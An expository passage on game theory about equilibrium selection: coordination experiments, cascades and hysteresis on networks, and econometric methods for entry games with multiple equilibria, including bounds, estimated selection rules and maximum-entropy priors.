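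The theory also implies that public information makes outcomes harder to predict, because it allows several equilibria. The experimenters found no sign of this. When everybody saw Y, a single threshold separated success from failure in 24 of 26 cases, and thresholds varied between groups about as much as they did with private numbers. But public information lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points, so successful attacks became slightly more common.

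One simple rule fitted the public sessions better than any of the theories. It assumes each person believes that every other person will independently take the risky option with probability 2/3, which gives thresholds of 40 and 52. Heinemann and colleagues derived the 2/3 from the data, so the rule needs testing on new groups. Still, its fit suggests that people's beliefs were neither uniform nor as confident as payoff dominance requires. In a later experiment with one-shot games, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) again found that aggregate behaviour was fairly predictable, although no Nash equilibrium described it.

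### Networks and hysteresis

*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) applies methods from the physics of disordered magnets to people who respond only to their neighbours on a random network. Each person takes up an action if the share of their neighbours already doing so reaches a threshold, which varies from person to person.

A population in which nobody has taken up the action can stay that way even if everyone would be better off if they all took it up. Duncan Watts worked out when a single person can set off a cascade. If everyone has four neighbours, more than a third of people must be willing to take up the action when just one neighbour has. Otherwise the change usually dies out after a few steps.

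Dall'Asta finds that full take-up can be stochastically stable even where no cascade would start, provided thresholds are low enough. When everybody has the same threshold, it must be below 1/2, the same condition as for risk dominance. With a threshold of 3/4, as in Ana and Ben's stag hunt, the long-run prediction is that everybody hunts hares.

Stochastic stability may again be a poor guide to what happens in practice. The number of equilibria in which only some clusters have taken up the action grows exponentially with the number of people. Dall'Asta's simulated players often got stuck in one of these equilibria if they made few mistakes or gave a lot of weight to past experience.

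In the same models, a population's equilibrium can depend on whether a payoff has been rising or falling. Suppose that a large group is hunting stags, nobody makes mistakes, and the payoff from hares starts at 1 and slowly rises. Everybody keeps hunting stags until the payoff from hares exceeds 4. If it then falls, everybody keeps hunting hares until it is below 0, because a lone stag hunter gets 0. When the payoff from hares is 3, the group therefore hunts stags if the payoff has risen from 1, and hares if it has fallen from above 4.

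Physicists call this hysteresis. As a field opposing a magnet's direction slowly strengthens and then reverses, the magnet flips at one field strength on the way up and at a different one on the way down. If people differ in their thresholds, some switch early and may lead others to switch, so the change can come in a series of smaller jumps. Dall'Asta finds the lowest level of take-up at which the population in the network can settle, using a method that physicists developed to calculate the hysteresis loop of a disordered magnet.

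## Two firms and a market with room for one

Unlike hunters in a stag hunt, who do best by making the same choice, two firms considering the same small market do best by making opposite choices. Suppose a town has enough customers for one cinema. A firm that opens alone earns 1, but if both open, each loses 1. A firm that stays out earns 0. Firm 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 stays out |
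|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 enters | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one firm enters and the other stays out. If firm 2 enters with probability p, firm 1 expects (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p from entering, which equals the 0 from staying out when p = 1/2. There is therefore a third equilibrium, in which each firm enters with probability 1/2. A theory that treats identical firms alike must choose this one.

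| | Firm 1 only | Firm 2 only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Equal-odds selection | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

As with Ana and Ben's meetings, records of many towns would soon distinguish the two hypotheses. A single town with two cinemas would rule out equal-odds selection.

This test works only if the economist knows that every town has room for exactly one cinema. Usually the records show who entered but not what anyone earned, and a town with two cinemas may simply be big enough for both. The economist then has to estimate profits from the same records used to infer how the firms choose among equilibria.

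### Probabilities that add up to 140%

Suppose a firm would earn v alone and v − 2 if its rival also entered. In the cinema game, v is 1 for both firms. A firm with v below 0 stays out, and one with v above 2 enters whatever the other does. A firm with v between 0 and 2 enters only if the other stays out. The firms know each other's v, but the economist sees only some of what affects v, such as the town's population, and treats the rest as random.

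Statisticians commonly estimate such a model by finding the profit figures that make the records most probable, so they need the probability of each outcome under any given figures. Suppose that, under one set of figures, 30% of markets can hold only firm 1, 30% only firm 2, and 40% either firm. Firm 1 alone is then an equilibrium in 70% of markets, and firm 2 alone is an equilibrium in 70%. These shares add up to 140% because both include the 40% of markets that can hold either firm.

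*Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) describes this as a likelihood that sums to more than 1. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) calls such a model incomplete. To complete it, the economist needs a selection rule that divides the contested 40%.

| What happens in the contested markets | Firm 1 only | Firm 2 only | Both | Neither |
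|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-odds selection | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Firm 1 always gets the market | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixing (if v is 1 for both firms) | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Any division between the two pure equilibria | 30–70% | 30–70% | 0 | 0 |

### Equal odds by assumption

An economist with no idea which firm wins contested markets may give each a probability of 1/2. This applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. These odds describe the economist's own ignorance, whereas a hunter's uniform belief is about another player.

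Equal odds needn't match how often each firm wins. If the better-known firm always wins, an economist who doesn't know which firm that is may be right to give each even odds in any one town, but the count over 100 contested towns will be 100 to 0. Assuming equal odds can also distort the profit estimates. Suppose firm 1 wins every contested market in the example, so it serves 70% of all markets and firm 2 serves 30%. An economist who correctly takes 40% of markets to be contested, but splits them evenly, will conclude that only firm 1 could operate profitably in 50% of markets and only firm 2 in 10%, when the true figure for each is 30%. This makes firm 1 look more profitable than it is.

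In *Modèles d'équations simultanées pour variables endogènes fictives* (1997), the French version of a 1984 working paper, Bjorn and Vuong used such a rule to study whether husbands and wives take paid work. Each spouse either always works, never works, does the same as the other or does the opposite. Of the 16 combinations, 12 have a single pure equilibrium. If both spouses want to match, or both want to differ, there are two pure equilibria, and Bjorn and Vuong gave each a probability of 1/2. If one wants to match and the other to differ, there is no pure equilibrium, as in matching pennies, and they gave each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4.

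Bjorn and Vuong fitted the model to 2,020 American couples. They found weak evidence that a husband was less likely to work if his wife did. A wife was more likely to work if her husband did, which they could not explain. Because these effects have opposite signs, no couple in the estimated model has two equilibria, so the rule of 1/2 each was never applied and the estimates are no evidence for or against it. Bjorn and Vuong pointed out that the rule can be tested. An economist could let the odds vary with the characteristics of the household and see whether the estimated odds differ from 1/2.

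Kooreman (1994), in *Estimation of Econometric Models of Some Discrete Games*, compared several models of the same decision using data on Dutch couples. Besides Nash equilibrium, he considered models in which one spouse moves first and models in which couples never settle for an outcome if another would be better for one spouse and no worse for the other. If one cinema firm moves first, it enters and the other stays out. The economist then needs no selection rule but has to assume which firm moves first, and that assumption determines which firm enters.

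### Bounds instead of a rule

Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, and later Steven Berry, avoided the problem by predicting only how many firms enter. In the example, every market has exactly one firm, regardless of which one enters. Ciliberto and Tamer explain why this approach fails when firms differ. A market might hold either one large firm or two small ones, so the number of firms also depends on which equilibrium occurs.

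Their own method assumes no rule at all. For any set of profit figures, they calculate a lower and an upper bound on how often each outcome should occur:

1. Draw random values for the part of each firm's profit that the economist can't see.
2. Check every possible combination of entrants to see whether it is an equilibrium.
3. If there is only one equilibrium, count it towards both of its bounds. If there are several, count each towards its upper bound only.
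4. Repeat many times, then keep the profit figures if the observed frequencies lie within the bounds, allowing for sampling error.

In the example, the bounds for firm 1 are 30% and 70%. If firm 1 alone served 75% of real markets, those profit figures would be inconsistent with the data, however the contested markets were divided. A share of 45% would not rule them out.

Ciliberto and Tamer applied this to 2,742 US airline markets in 2001, each a pair of airports. Their players were American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of medium-sized airlines and a group of small low-cost ones. When they assumed that every airline hurts its rivals equally, 83.7% of markets had several equilibria that differed in which airlines flew. When they let these effects differ between airlines, the share rose to 95%, and in 52% of markets the equilibria also differed in how many airlines flew. A selection rule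 would therefore have affected the predictions for nearly every market.

In the model's units, American's presence lowered a rival's profit by 8.8 to 10.9, and the presence of small low-cost airlines lowered it by 14.6 to 19.6. These ranges don't overlap, so the conclusion that the low-cost airlines deterred rivals more than American did holds however the market selects among pure equilibria.

They also simulated the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field. The model predicted that the share of routes from that airport with no service would fall by about 64%. Multiple equilibria don't make this prediction less precise, because a route stays empty only if no airline could profit from flying it alone, and then no service is the only equilibrium. For individual airlines, the model gave only upper bounds on the share of routes they would serve, 46%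 for American and 47% for Southwest.

Tamer gave conditions under which the data determine the profits in a two-firm game exactly, even though the model only puts bounds on outcomes. Suppose some cost affects only firm 2 and is so high in some markets that firm 2 would never enter. In those markets, firm 1 decides as if it had no rival, so the economist can work out its profits from how often it enters. Tamer also found that using the information in the contested outcomes gives more precise estimates than earlier methods.

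### Estimating the rule

Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, treat the selection rule as something to estimate along with the profits. They explain the idea with a coordination game like Ana and Ben's, and it works the same way for the cinemas. Suppose that the economist knows the payoffs and finds the following in a large number of towns:

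| Firm 1 only | Firm 2 only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5% | 5% |

Both firms enter the same town only under equal mixing, and then only a quarter of the time. Since 5% of towns have both firms, the firms must be mixing in 20% of towns. Mixing also produces 5% of towns with only firm 1 and 5% with only firm 2. The pure equilibrium with firm 1 therefore occurs in 45% of towns and the one with firm 2 in 35%.

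In most applications, the economist doesn't know the payoffs, and larger games can have more equilibria than there are frequencies to estimate their probabilities from. Bajari and colleagues therefore assume that an equilibrium's probability depends only on a few of its features. The probability is proportional to exp(β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + …), where each y is 1 if the equilibrium has the corresponding feature and 0 if it doesn't. All equilibria are equally likely if every β is 0.

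They estimated the β's from 414 highway paving contracts in California in 1999 and 2000. The players were the four largest contractors, each deciding whether to pay to prepare a bid.

| Feature of the equilibrium | β | 95% interval | Effect on its odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total profit | 6.44 | 5.62 to 7.51 | Multiplied by about 620 |
| Highest product of payoffs among pure equilibria | 4.41 | 2.97 to 6.48 | Multiplied by about 80 |
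| Pareto-dominated by another equilibrium | −5.38 | −6.72 to −4.10 | Divided by about 220 |
| Pure | −1.35 | −2.49 to 0.20 | Divided by about 4 |

These results rule out the possibility that all the equilibria are equally likely. Bajari and colleagues think that the strong effect of total profit reflects tacit collusion, since contractors are not allowed to discuss their bids but meet in auction after auction. They also report that mixed equilibria are more likely than pure ones, but the interval for the β that measures this difference includes zero.

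The estimated rule can't predict whether firm 1 or firm 2 gets a contested market. The cinema game's two pure equilibria tie on all four features, so the rule gives them equal odds whatever the β's are. An economist who wanted to test those odds would have to add a feature that distinguishes the firms, such as which is better known.

Ciliberto and Tamer simulated the repeal of the Wright Amendment using only estimated bounds. Bajari and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that an economist can't simulate a new policy this way. But an estimated rule for which equilibrium is chosen would have given Ciliberto and Tamer single probabilities instead of upper bounds.

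### A probability for everything the players might do

Wolpert and Bono (2014), in *Distribution-Valued Solution Concepts*, go further and argue that game theory should produce a probability distribution over everything the players might do, including every way of randomising, rather than a set of equilibria. Such a set implicitly gives probability zero to all other behaviour and leaves open how likely each equilibrium is. An earlier version of the paper bases the argument on the axioms of Bayesian rationality, which require anyone reasoning under uncertainty to use probabilities.

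Their practical argument concerns people who have to act on a prediction. Suppose a council can spend 1.5 on a licensing scheme that guarantees exactly one cinema, and that having two cinemas or none costs the public 10. The scheme is a waste of money if the firms play a pure equilibrium. If they mix equally, they fail half the time, at an average cost of 5, and the scheme is worth it. To decide, the council needs to know the probability of failure as well as the three equilibria, because the scheme is worth it only if that probability is above 15%.

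Wolpert's *Information Theory* derives the distribution from entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Under the maximum entropy principle, one chooses the most even distribution that fits what one knows, because any other would add information that one doesn't have. If an observer knows how the other players behave and what a player earns on average, the principle gives each of that player's actions a probability proportional to exp(β × expected payoff). This is the logit rule from the stag hunt, with β as 1/T, but here it describes an observer's best guess and not a player's mistakes.

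The selection problem remains, because at β = 4 the formula has three solutions for the cinema game: each firm enters half the time, or one enters 98% of the time and the other 2%, or the reverse. As β grows, these approach the three Nash equilibria. To compare them, an observer also needs a distribution over the solutions, which Wolpert and Bono's proposal supplies.

Any such distribution depends on a prior, the probabilities the observer starts with. The principle of indifference doesn't determine the prior, because assigning equal probabilities gives different results depending on how the observer lists the possibilities.

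| Even spread over | Firm 1 only | Firm 2 only | Both | Neither | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two pure equilibria | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three equilibria | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 17% |
| The four outcomes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 50% |
| The number of entrants (0, 1 or 2) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 67% |

Each row treats the two firms alike, so in every row both firms have the same chance of being alone in the market. But the council should pay for the scheme under every row except the first.

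Using entropy doesn't avoid this problem. In Wolpert's formula, the entropy of a distribution P is −∑ P ln(P/μ), where μ is a set of reference weights. If the observer knows nothing else, the distribution with the highest entropy is μ itself, so choosing μ means choosing the prior. Wolpert calls the uniform distribution the least informative, but the distribution in every row of the table is uniform over something.

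Wolpert and Bono could reply that a set of equilibria also depends on an extreme prior, one that rules out all other behaviour in advance. Evidence can correct a less extreme prior. If one town in ten ends up with two cinemas or none, observers who began with different estimates of the chance of failure will come to agree on about 10%, provided none began with zero. When firms enter a market only once and there are no similar markets to compare, the prior largely determines the prediction.
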